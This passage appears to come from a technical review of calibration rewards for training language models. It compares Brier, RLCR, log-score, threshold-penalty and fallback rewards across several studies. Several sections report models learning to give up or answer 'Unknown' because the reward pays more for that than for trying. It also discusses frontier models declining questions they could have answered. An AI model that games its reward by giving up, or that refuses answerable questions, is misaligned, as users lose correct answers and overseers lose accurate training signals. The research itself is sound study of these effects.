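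The usual measures of calibration improved as the model's accuracy fell. On HotpotQA-Modified, going from k = 1 to k = 2 lowered the ECE from 0.06 to 0.04 and the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.12, and raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.89. On DeepMath, the model that had stopped solving problems had an ECE of 0.005. A developer who compared the two runs on these measures alone would choose k = 2 on both datasets. The average RLCR reward, which is the accuracy minus the Brier score, is higher for k = 1 on both.

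### Why some datasets escaped

With the same k = 2 reward, accuracy collapsed on DeepMath but hardly changed on BigMath, probably because the model could become more accurate on BigMath. Under this reward, trying to answer correctly is worthwhile only if the model's accuracy is above 50%. When trained for correctness alone, the model reached 67% on BigMath and 66% on HotpotQA, but only 42% on DeepMath and HotpotQA-Modified.

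The model started below 50% on all four, though, so it would learn to give up unless it improved first. It was also badly overconfident. Before reinforcement learning, it got 16% of the DeepMath problems right and stated an average confidence of 93%. Those responses earned an average of about −1.3 at k = 2 and −0.56 at k = 1, compared with 0 for giving up. But at k = 1, the model could make any attempt worthwhile by lowering its confidence.

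Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this kind of competition directly in *Honesty Is a Race*. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion follows from certain facts and rules. Answering "yes" always earned a fixed reward, even when it was wrong. Answering "no" earned a larger reward, but only if a program accepted the model's supporting work. In one set of four runs, an attempt at "no" was initially worth 5% less on average than the safe "yes". The model attempted "no" less often at first, but it was also getting better at these attempts. The rate of attempts recovered in all four runs, and by the end the model gave the honest "no" on 68–85% of the puzzles that called for it.

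In four control runs, the program rewarded "no" at random, at the model's original success rate, so improving earned no extra reward. The honest answer almost disappeared in all four. On harder puzzles, where attempts were initially worth 8% less, none of three ordinary runs recovered. So a model can recover under a reward that favours giving up, but in these experiments it did so only when the reward was close to the threshold.

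Bottman and Oblomkov recommend rewarding attempts generously at first and reducing that reward once the model succeeds more often. For a calibration reward, this would mean starting with a small k and raising it later. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) does something similar with a calibration reward based on how far a model's sampled answers agree with each other. The calibration weight starts below the correctness weight and ends above it, when right answers have become common. With a Brier reward on stated confidence, such a schedule would help the model through the early stage, but at a final k of 2 the model would still earn more by giving up on any question it had less than a 50% chance of answering correctly.

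The hard BigMath problems don't fit this account well. The model solved only 32% of them, so at k = 2 it should have answered "Unknown" to most, yet it kept attempting them and its accuracy barely fell. Its average stated confidence on these problems was 46%, which suggests that it couldn't reliably identify the ones it would fail. It may also have rarely answered "Unknown" to math problems that included all the necessary information, and training can only reinforce responses that the model sometimes gives.

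### Two newer models

Tan and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA-Modified experiment with Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. They also had a separate language model judge whether each response had given up. The results for the hard questions were as follows:

| Training | Qwen 3, right | Qwen 3, gave up | Gemma 4, right | Gemma 4, gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 27% | 9% | 42% |
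| Correctness only | 21% | 6% | 17% | 0% |
| Brier, k = 1 | 19% | 25% | 21% | 3% |
| Brier, k = 2 | 14% | 53% | 7% | 67% |
| Log, k = 1 | 11% | 66% | 18% | 9% |
| Brier alone | 0% | 95% | 0% | 100% |

At k = 2, both models gave up on more than half of the hard questions. On easy questions, where trying usually brings a higher reward, they gave up on 3% and 11%. The log score at k = 1 had the expected effect on Qwen 3 but not on Gemma 4, which was slightly more accurate with it than with the correctness reward alone. Gemma 4 trained for only 60 steps, which may have been too few for it to find the strategy with the higher reward.

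Qwen 3 was also trained on DeepMath, the dataset on which k = 2 had led the smaller model to give up. It got 69% of the problems right with the Brier reward at k = 2, 70% with the same reward at k = 1, and 79% with the log score at k = 1. The comparison is rough because many of its responses broke the required format, but clearly neither the Brier reward at k = 2 nor the log score at k = 1 made it give up. Giving up is seldom worthwhile for a model that can solve most of the problems in a dataset. Whether a value of k above 1 is safe therefore depends on both the model and the questions, whereas values up to 1 never reward giving up.

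### Rewards that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence

Many rewards pass the three-part test, but they differ in how much they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. The Brier reward penalizes both equally. Tan and colleagues constructed one family of rewards that penalizes overconfidence less and another that penalizes underconfidence less, each with a setting that controls the size of the difference. The first family's extreme case is the correctness-only reward. The second's is the *Brier-log hybrid*, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It behaves like half the RLCR reward at low confidence and like the log score at high confidence.

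The next table runs from one extreme to the other. The second and third columns give the average reward lost by a model whose confidence is 70% but that reports a different number. The fourth and fifth give average confidence minus accuracy after training Qwen2.5-3B, in percentage points.

| Reward | Loss from saying 90% | Loss from saying 50% | Overconfidence, BigMath | Overconfidence, HotpotQA | Accuracy, easy DeepMath |
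|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 32 | 33 | 53% |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 18 | 33 | 53% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 4 | 13 | 53% |
| Brier, k = 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2 | 12 | 51% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4 | 11 | 49% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | 1 | 11 | 33% |

The honest report scores best under every reward below the first row, but under Overconfidence-1000 its advantage is so small that the model was still overconfident by 18 points on BigMath after 500 steps. On HotpotQA it ended up as overconfident as the model whose reward ignored confidence, so a correct incentive can be too small to have a visible effect. Overconfidence-4 penalizes these two mistakes about half as much as the Brier reward does, and it did nearly as well.

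The bottom row is harder to explain. The hybrid passes the test, since a right answer always receives at least as much reward as a wrong one. Yet the model trained with it got only 33% of the easy DeepMath problems right, compared with 51% for the Brier reward at k = 1. Tan and colleagues attribute this to slow learning. The model began far too confident, and the hybrid penalizes confident mistakes severely, so training favoured responses with low confidence. Those responses were also the least likely to be right, so there were fewer right answers to reinforce. Once confidence was low, the hybrid gave little incentive to improve. An honest attempt with a 10% chance of success receives an average reward of 0.005 under the hybrid and 0.01 under the Brier reward.

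*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues more generally that a scoring rule can be optimal in theory even though a model that learns in small steps under a KL penalty can't reach its optimum. The hybrid's poor result was specific to this model and dataset. Its accuracy on BigMath was normal, and with the hybrid, Qwen 3 got 74% of the DeepMath problems right.

In three runs on HotpotQA-Modified, the 3-billion-parameter model got stuck in a different way. Its average confidence settled near 10% and stayed there for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. In one response it explained that a source stated the answer directly, then gave a confidence of 10. Tan and colleagues think the model misread the scale as running from 0 to 10, and that training reinforced the mistake because 10% was closer to the truth than its earlier, very high confidences. But one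 of the three runs rewarded only correctness, so the calibration reward can't be the whole explanation. The problem mostly disappeared when the team repeated the runs, which is a reason not to read too much into any single result in these tables.

### Where a larger weight moves the incentive

Tan and colleagues use the slope f(p) − g(p) to find where a reward encourages giving up. For the Brier reward it equals

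1 − k + 2kp.

The same expression has a further implication that they don't discuss. It measures how much an honest model gains from a small increase in its chance of being right, so it shows how k divides the incentive to improve between hard and easy questions:

| Chance of being right | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
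| 90% | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

As k rises, the incentive to improve accuracy shrinks on questions the model usually gets wrong and grows on questions it usually gets right. It stays the same on questions the model has a 50% chance of getting right, and its average over all chances from 0% to 100% is always 1. Giving up at k = 2 is the extreme form of this shift, which begins as soon as k is above zero. Under RLCR, the shift already makes early progress on hard questions worth little.

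The expression also describes the signal the training algorithm receives. If two responses to a question both state a confidence of 10%, but only one is right, their rewards differ by 1 at k = 0 and by 0.2 at k = 1. At a stated confidence of 90%, the difference at k = 1 is 1.8. An overconfident model therefore gets a strong signal about which answers are right, and the signal on hard questions weakens as the model becomes calibrated. This might be a reason to let accuracy improve before pushing confidence down.

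The evidence for such a shift at k = 1 is suggestive but mixed. Before training, Qwen 3 gave up on 27% of the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions. Training with the correctness reward reduced this to 6%, but RLCR left it at 25%, perhaps because the small reward for attempting an unlikely answer was too weak to change its behavior. Gemma 4, by contrast, almost stopped giving up under RLCR. For Qwen2.5-3B, raising k from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on easy BigMath problems and 1.1 on hard ones, but by about 2 points on both easy and hard DeepMath problems.

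A run at k = 0.5 would test the idea better, since it should keep three times as much incentive on the 10% questions as k = 1. Tan and colleagues didn't try any Brier weight between 0 and 1. The closest result comes from Xuan and colleagues, whose 3-billion-parameter search model was right twice as often at k = 1/3 as at k = 1.

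## A stated penalty for wrong answers

Models trained at k = 2 often wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, whether or not their developers wanted them to. A developer who wants a model to decline some questions can give declining its own reward and state the penalty for a wrong answer.

### The price of an error

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared language models to students who guess when an exam question is hard. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*, the same researchers propose a scoring system that discourages guessing. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right then earns

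p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

on average. This is positive only when p is above t, so the model should answer when it is more than t confident and decline when it is less. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The table gives the average score for answering:

| Chance of being right | t = 50% (penalty 1) | t = 75% (penalty 3) | t = 90% (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
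| 30% | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Giving partial credit for declining creates the same incentive. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, it makes sense to answer only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

Kalai and colleagues designed this for benchmarks, and they want each question to state the scoring rule. They tested four models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with and without a simple check against errors. In the check, the model writes two answers and declines if it judges them inconsistent. When only right answers counted and the prompt didn't mention scoring, the check lowered every model's score, by between 3 and 13 percentage points, because it removed some right answers along with the wrong ones. A developer who cared about that score would leave it out. With a penalty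 of 1, the average scores were as follows:

| Model | Penalty not mentioned | Penalty mentioned | Penalty mentioned, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models scored better when the prompt mentioned the penalty, and they declined more often as it rose. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes frontier models as "penalty-blind" when the prompt states a penalty, which is too strong for these four. But they didn't adjust nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

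### From many thresholds to one scoring rule

A single threshold reveals only which side of t the model's probability is on. To get a number, a developer can have the model state a confidence c and imagine many users with different thresholds, each of whom uses the answer only if c is at least t. The model's reward is the total of these users' scores, with a weight w(t) on each threshold:

- For a right answer, the reward is the integral of w(t) from 0 to c.
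- For a wrong answer, it is minus the integral of w(t)·t/(1 − t) from 0 to c.

With equal weights, w(t) = 1, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). This is the Brier-log hybrid, which gave low accuracy on DeepMath. Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives the RLCR reward, in which a right answer earns 2c − c², which equals 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c².

The two rules differ most for confident mistakes. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence earns −3.62 under equal weights and −0.98 under RLCR, because equal weights give more influence to users for whom an error does 50 or 100 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

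Whether thresholds are weighted equally depends on the units of the payoffs, however. RLCR also weights all thresholds equally under the payoffs used earlier, 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. The hybrid's weighting is based on the assumption that a right answer is worth the same to every user, while RLCR's is based on the assumption that the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer is the same for every user. Neither is obviously more neutral, so a developer has to decide how much weight to give the most cautious users.

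The Brier reward with calibration weight k equals k times the RLCR reward plus (1 − k) times the correctness reward. The correctness reward is the score of a user with t = 0, who uses every answer. At k = 0.5, half the weight is on such users and half is on users spread over all the thresholds. At k = 1, users with t = 0 have no extra weight. At k = 2, their extra weight is −1, so every right answer counts as a loss in that part of the reward, which is why giving up can bring a higher reward than trying. Tan and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, every reward that passes their test is a weighted total over thresholds plus a fixed bonus for right answers, where neither the weights nor the bonus can be negative.

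The log score corresponds to w(t) = 1/t. These weights add up to infinity near t = 0, so the log score needs a floor.

### Training on averaged thresholds

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Jiayun Wu and colleagues first tried to train a model on the thresholds directly. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct mathematics problems, drew a random threshold t for each one, and stated t and the penalty in the prompt. The model declined to answer about equally often at every threshold. It declined even at t = 0, where there is no penalty for a wrong answer, and it was often less accurate there than a model trained only for correctness.

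They then had the model state a confidence and gave it a reward averaged over thresholds. One version used the RLCR reward. Another put more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, which gives a log-type reward. They also tried taking the confidence from the *critic*, a second network that the training algorithm PPO uses to predict the reward. The critic learns by minimizing squared error, so its prediction should approach the probability of success without the model stating a confidence.

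The next table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The calibration error is a smoothed version of the ECE. The last column shows how many times larger the ratio of right to wrong answers becomes when the model declines to answer if its confidence is below a threshold, averaged over all thresholds.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Improvement in ratio |
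|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| Correctness only | 36% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.1 |
| RLCR reward | 40% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Log-type reward | 36% | 0.17 | 0.85 | 3.0 |
| Critic's prediction | 39% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5, without this training | 68% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 solved far more problems, but its stated confidence was less useful for deciding which answers to discard. With only 100 problems, the small differences in accuracy between the trained models could easily be due to chance.

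The choice of thresholds seems to have affected the results. On two years of AIME, an easier competition, the log-type reward again improved the ratio more than the RLCR reward (by factors of 3.7 and 3.9, compared with 3.2 and 3.0), but the RLCR reward had the higher AUROC (0.95 or more, compared with about 0.90). However, the researchers trained the log-type version with GRPO and the RLCR version with PPO, so the algorithm may explain some of these differences.

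They also tested the models on SimpleQA, although the training had covered only mathematics. The RLCR reward reduced the calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The model was right only 6% of the time, so an error of 0.46 still means its confidence was far too high. The critic's error was 0.67.

In a further experiment, the model gave a confidence for each step of a solution, though the reward still depended only on the final answer. If the step confidences are multiplied, the model can earn a good calibration reward without identifying the faulty steps. In a wrong ten-step solution, a confidence of 80% in every step gives a combined confidence of 11%, which is rewarded even though 80% is far too high for the faulty steps. Using the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to identify the weakest step. The AUROC for individual steps was 0.62 before training,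 0.74 after training with multiplication and 0.79 after training with the lowest confidence.

### Why the model ignored the threshold

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, Zefeng He and colleagues trace the failure with thresholds in the prompt to two problems. The first is that GRPO usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. If two of eight responses are right and six are wrong, the right ones score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58 after GRPO subtracts the average and divides, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects the update only if a group contains all three kinds of response (right, wrong and declined), and such groups were rare.

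The second problem is that, without the division, questions with high thresholds dominate the updates, because the penalty is 9 at t = 0.9 and would be 99 at t = 0.99. The researchers therefore multiplied all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b. This doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, but it makes the rewards smaller at high thresholds. At t = 0.9, raising b from 0 to 1 changes the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0.1 and the reward for a wrong answer from −9 to −0.9.

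All values of b have the same best policy, but they led to different behavior during training. With b fixed at 0, the model learned early to distinguish thresholds, but the share of questions it declined fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 1, it hardly distinguished them. The researchers chose to raise b from 0 to 1 over the run and called the method *RLEC*. However, the different choices of b gave broadly similar results on the final benchmarks.

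The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. If the model had answered only when it was at least 90% likely to be right, its accuracy at the highest threshold would have been at least 90%. Most of the shortfall was on questions about facts. On a version of SimpleQA, accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the threshold, while on school mathematics it was never below the threshold.

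### Rewarding a safe fallback

Declining to answer is one example of a safe fallback. A model working as an agent might instead undo its changes to a database or hand the task to another model. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Daman Arora and colleagues give a reward of 1 for success, c for falling back and 0 for an error. This is Kalai and colleagues' partial-credit scheme, with the fallback reward c as the threshold. (In the rest of this section, c is the fallback reward and not a stated confidence.)

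Ordinary reinforcement learning was very sensitive to c. In one test, a small network could either find its way through a maze or walk to a safe square that was easy to reach. The researchers trained it with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. With c = 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. With c = 0.2, it still solved the maze sometimes but soon stopped improving. At every value they tried from 0.3 upwards, it quickly learned to go to the safe square every time. When the chance of solving the maze is less than c, going to the safe square earns more than trying the maze, and once nearly every attempt ends at the safe square, there are almost no successes to reinforce.

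Their method, *GracefulRL*, replaces the average reward for each task with

(1 − c) ln P(success) + c ln(1 − P(error)).

The logarithm gives each success more weight when successes are rare. Suppose c = 0.5 and eight responses include one success, six fallbacks and one error. Before subtracting the group's average, the algorithm gives the success 0.5/1 + 0.5/7 = 0.57 and each fallback 0.5/7 = 0.07. The success therefore counts eight times as much as a fallback, compared with twice as much under the plain reward. The algorithm also adds a smoothing parameter, ε, to both denominators. With ε = 1, the success counts five times as much as a fallback. A larger ε makes the updates less erratic but moves them further from the intended objective.

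The logarithms also change the best behavior. When an attempt's probability of success, p, is below c, the plain reward favors falling back every time. Under the new objective, the best policy still attempts the task in (1 − c)/(1 − p) of its responses, or 22% when c = 0.8 and p = 0.1. This gives the model a chance to improve, but c is no longer a strict threshold. If no sampled response succeeds, the first term has no effect on the update, and the model learns to fall back.

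Arora and colleagues trained one model on mathematics at five values of c, with a sentence in the prompt setting the level of caution. The prompt told the model always to attempt an answer at c = 0, and to be careful and avoid guessing at c = 0.8. On AIME, the 4-billion-parameter model was wrong 79.1% of the time with the first prompt and 8.9% with the second, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. Because the model had been right at most 21% of the time with the first prompt, that fall means it lost at least one in seven of its right answers. Even with the cautious prompt, no more than about two-thirds of the answers it gave were right, well short of 80%.

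The caution carried over to AbstentionBench, a collection of questions from other fields, many of them unanswerable. The F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. It rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary instruction-trained model of the same size.

Arora and colleagues also trained models to play Minesweeper, where revealing a mine counts as an error and running out of turns without hitting one counts as a fallback. These are the results on 500 new puzzles:

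| Fallback reward c | Method | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Success only | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| 0.25 | GracefulRL | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | GracefulRL | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | GracefulRL | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | RLOO | 0% | 0% |

At c = 0.5, GracefulRL had more successes and fewer errors than training for success alone. The researchers suggest that learning to avoid mines kept the model in positions from which it could still finish. The model trained only for success made most of its errors late in the game, when a risky move was the only way left to earn any reward. The margin of error on the success rates is about four points, so the improvement at c = 0.5 is unlikely to be due to the choice of test puzzles, though another training run might give a different result.

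### Needless refusals

The main objection to a high penalty is that it teaches models to decline questions they could have answered. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the reward for abstaining controls a trade-off between accuracy and false answers. A high fixed threshold also weakens the incentive to learn. When a model's chance of answering correctly is below the threshold, its best expected score is 0, which it gets by abstaining. At t = 0.9, raising that chance from 50% to 80% therefore does not improve its best expected score.

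Jiayun Wu and colleagues take the questions a model declines at threshold t and check what share it would have answered correctly. If that share is above t, the model is declining too often. By this test, several frontier models were too cautious at low thresholds.

Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results allow a rough version of the same check. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions, while the older o4-mini declined 3%. GPT-5-mini answered 16% correctly and 21% incorrectly, compared with 21% and 77% for o4-mini. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it declined only 1.5%, and about 9% of the extra answers were right. So its refusals were mostly sensible for users who only wanted answers that had more than a roughly 10% chance of being right, but users who wanted its best guess on everything would miss some right answers.

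Stating the threshold in the prompt lets the same model serve both kinds of user. At a threshold of 0, the 4-billion-parameter RLEC model was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only for correctness. At 30 billion parameters, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%. Training with penalties of up to 9 therefore reduced the models' ability to answer little or not at all. On AIME problems, raising the threshold from a low level removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones.

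Training one model to handle every threshold may reduce its performance. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model trained on a range of penalties, and the paper suggests penalizing unnecessary refusals in future work. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so the developer still has to choose a default.

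A stated confidence avoids this, because users can apply their own threshold after seeing the answer. Zefeng He and colleagues compared the two approaches by their average payoff over thresholds from 0 to 90%, again counting a right answer as 1 − t and a wrong one as −t. The RLCR model did better at 4 billion parameters (0.235, compared with 0.214 for RLEC), but RLEC did better at 30 billion (0.261, compared with 0.236).

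## Rewarding the answer and the confidence separately

At a calibration weight of 1, an honest attempt never earns less than giving up. With this reward, called RLCR, Damani and colleagues lost only about one point of accuracy on the questions they trained on. Other researchers have since used the same reward and lost more accuracy. Some of them now train the answer with the correctness reward and the confidence with the calibration reward, instead of adding the two together.

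Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, once for correctness only and once with RLCR. They tested both models on MATH-500 and on problems from two American school competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME:

| Test set | Correctness only | RLCR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 90.2% | −0.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1% | 75.0% | −1.1 |
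| AMC 2024 | 63.9% | 60.5% | −3.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 32.8% | −9.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 24.1% | −5.1 |
| Average | 60.4% | 56.5% | −3.9 |

RLCR barely lowered scores on the easiest set and lowered them most on the two hardest. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so 9.7 points is about three problems. But Llama-3.1-8B, which is much weaker at mathematics than Qwen3-8B, solved 36.3% of the 500 problems in MATH-500 after correctness-only training and 28.8% after RLCR. That gap is too large to blame on the choice of problems. In programming, RLCR also lowered scores more on a hard benchmark (5.3 points on LiveCodeBench v5) than on an easy one (1.3 points on HumanEval+).

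Part of the gap may come from the response format. When Ma and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to state a confidence as well as an answer, its average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.4%, less than a percentage point above RLCR's. But unlike the RLCR model, it had not been trained to state a confidence.

Accuracy can also fall late in training. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, the RLCR model's accuracy on AIME problems fell after about step 400 of 1,000, even as its Brier score improved. The researchers kept the version with the highest reward on MATH-500, which came from step 800, well after AIME accuracy peaked. Success rates under their own method, GracefulRL, generally kept rising during the same period, so long training doesn't always have this effect.

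The RLCR reward can rise while accuracy falls because an honest model receives an average reward of p² on a question it has a chance p of getting right. Suppose it has a 50% chance on each of two questions, so its average reward is 0.25. If training changes these chances to 90% and 5%, average accuracy drops to 47.5%, but the average reward rises to 0.41 and the average Brier penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.07. A reward for correctness alone would fall. Improving the model's chance on either question alone still increases the RLCR reward, so the problem arises only if the model improves on one question at the expense of another. The cause is the slope that Tan and colleagues calculated, which at k = 1 means that progress on hard questions adds little reward.

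### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues have a different explanation, which they call a gradient conflict. A *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the model's adjustable numbers raises some quantity fastest. They prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration point partly against each other if two assumptions hold. The first is that the model is overconfident on the question, meaning that its average confidence over many responses is higher than the share it gets right. The second is that its more confident responses are right more often than its less confident ones.

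Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, let φ be the confidence it states, and let ℓ be a loss that grows as average confidence c rises above accuracy. The overlap between the two gradients is then

−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ),

where Cov(R, φ) is the covariance, which is positive when confident responses are right more often. For an overconfident model ∂ℓ/∂c is positive too, so the overlap is negative.

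For example, suppose half of a model's responses to a question state 95% confidence and are right 70% of the time, and the other half state 75% confidence and are right 30% of the time. The model's average confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 50%. Training can lower the average confidence by making the 95% responses rarer, but those responses are more likely to be right.

However, the proof treats the accuracy in the calibration loss as fixed. If the 95% responses drop from 50% to 40% of the total, average confidence falls from 85% to 83%, but accuracy also falls, from 50% to 46%, so the gap between them grows from 35 points to 37. But replacing wrong responses with right ones raises accuracy by at least as much as it raises average confidence, because confidences can only lie between 0% and 100%. This doesn't make an overconfident model less calibrated, and it usually makes it more calibrated.

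The proposition also doesn't apply to RLCR, which compares each response's confidence with that response's own outcome. When confidence is above 50%, the Brier penalty is smaller for a right answer than for a wrong one, so it favours right answers, as the correctness reward does. Below 50%, it favours wrong answers and so opposes the correctness reward. This conflict occurs mostly on hard questions, after the model has stopped being overconfident, and it fits the losses on AIME better than a conflict caused by overconfidence does.

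Accuracy and calibration can have the same best solution even when their gradients conflict at one step of training. A model that answers every question correctly with 100% confidence is perfect on both. A weaker model can also improve its calibration without losing accuracy. The model in the example could keep all its answers and state 70% and 30% confidence instead of 95% and 75%.

In practice, it is hard to train a model's confidence without also changing its answer. GRPO gives each response a single score and applies it to every token. Suppose a model gives eight wrong responses to a hard question, four with 90% confidence and four with 10%. Under RLCR they receive −0.81 and −0.01, so training reinforces everything in the four low-confidence responses, including their faulty reasoning. Much of this effect averages out over many questions, but it makes each update noisier. With separate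 rewards, the eight wrong answers would receive the same reward, so only the confidences would change.

### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains only the model's stated confidence and doesn't reward the answer. The model first answers a question. The training program then treats that answer as fixed text and has the model state a confidence from 0 to 10.

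The reward is the log score, with probabilities kept between 0.001 and 0.999. The answer is already fixed, so the model can't earn more by choosing one that is sure to be wrong. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change which report is best. With eleven confidence levels, from 0 to 10, a model should say 10 only if its answer has more than about a 98% chance of being right. Under the Brier score, the cutoff would be 95%.

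Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained five models on TriviaQA questions:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 66.6% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 52.4% | 52.8% |
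| Gemma 2 9B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 66.9% | 68.3% |

The Qwen and Gemma models were less well calibrated afterwards than the Llama models, but their confidences separated right answers from wrong ones about as well. Confidences that rank answers correctly but are too high or too low are easy to correct after training, as with the X-ray scores.

For Llama 3, a small network that took the model's internal activations as input had a slightly lower ECE (0.019 compared with 0.023) but a lower AUROC (0.82). Sampling ten answers and measuring how well they agreed gave an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82, and required much more computation per question.

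The training carried over to some unfamiliar questions. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE stayed at about 0.29. The activation-reading network did worse than the trained model on both.

This method keeps accuracy roughly where it was, so a developer who also wants better answers has to train for them separately.

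### Two rewards in one training run

Ma and colleagues' method, *DCPO* (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), trains the answer and the confidence together. Each response contains reasoning and an answer, then a marker, then a confidence. DCPO uses gradient masking to apply a correctness reward only to the tokens before the marker and a confidence reward only to the tokens after it.

In this setup, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing for the answer, even though the confidence is accurate. The program also divides each reward by that reward's standard deviation across the group of eight responses. Multiplying the confidence reward by ten would therefore change nothing, so the developer doesn't need to choose k.

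In DCPO, Ma and colleagues also change the confidence target to the average of a response's own outcome (0 or 1) and the share of right answers in its group. If 60% of the group is right, the target is 80% for a right response and 30% for a wrong one. One response's outcome is a noisy estimate of the model's chance of success. On a question the model gets right half the time, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the share of right answers among eight responses. But that share is the same for all eight, so the model can't learn from it alone to tell its good responses from its bad ones.

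The confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and this target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose 60% of the model's responses are right and it can't tell which, so the honest report is 60%. That report would be off by 0.24 on average. A report of 80% would be off by 0 on the right responses and 0.5 on the wrong ones, which averages 0.20. DCPO therefore rewards the model for exaggerating its confidence. Squaring the difference would make 60% the best report in this case. Ma and colleagues prove that the best confidence under separate training equals the model's accuracy, but they assume a strictly proper rule, so the proof doesn't cover the reward they used.

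The results were good all the same:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average accuracy, all five sets | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 25.8% | 18.3% | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 88.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 90.2% | 32.8% | 24.1% | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 90.2% | 41.6% | 28.3% | 60.8% | 0.128 |

All four models stated a confidence in these tests. DCPO had an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. Ma and colleagues emphasize DCPO's reduction from 0.435, which was the untrained model's ECE. With the larger Qwen3-14B, RLCR had a slightly lower ECE than DCPO on two of the five sets.

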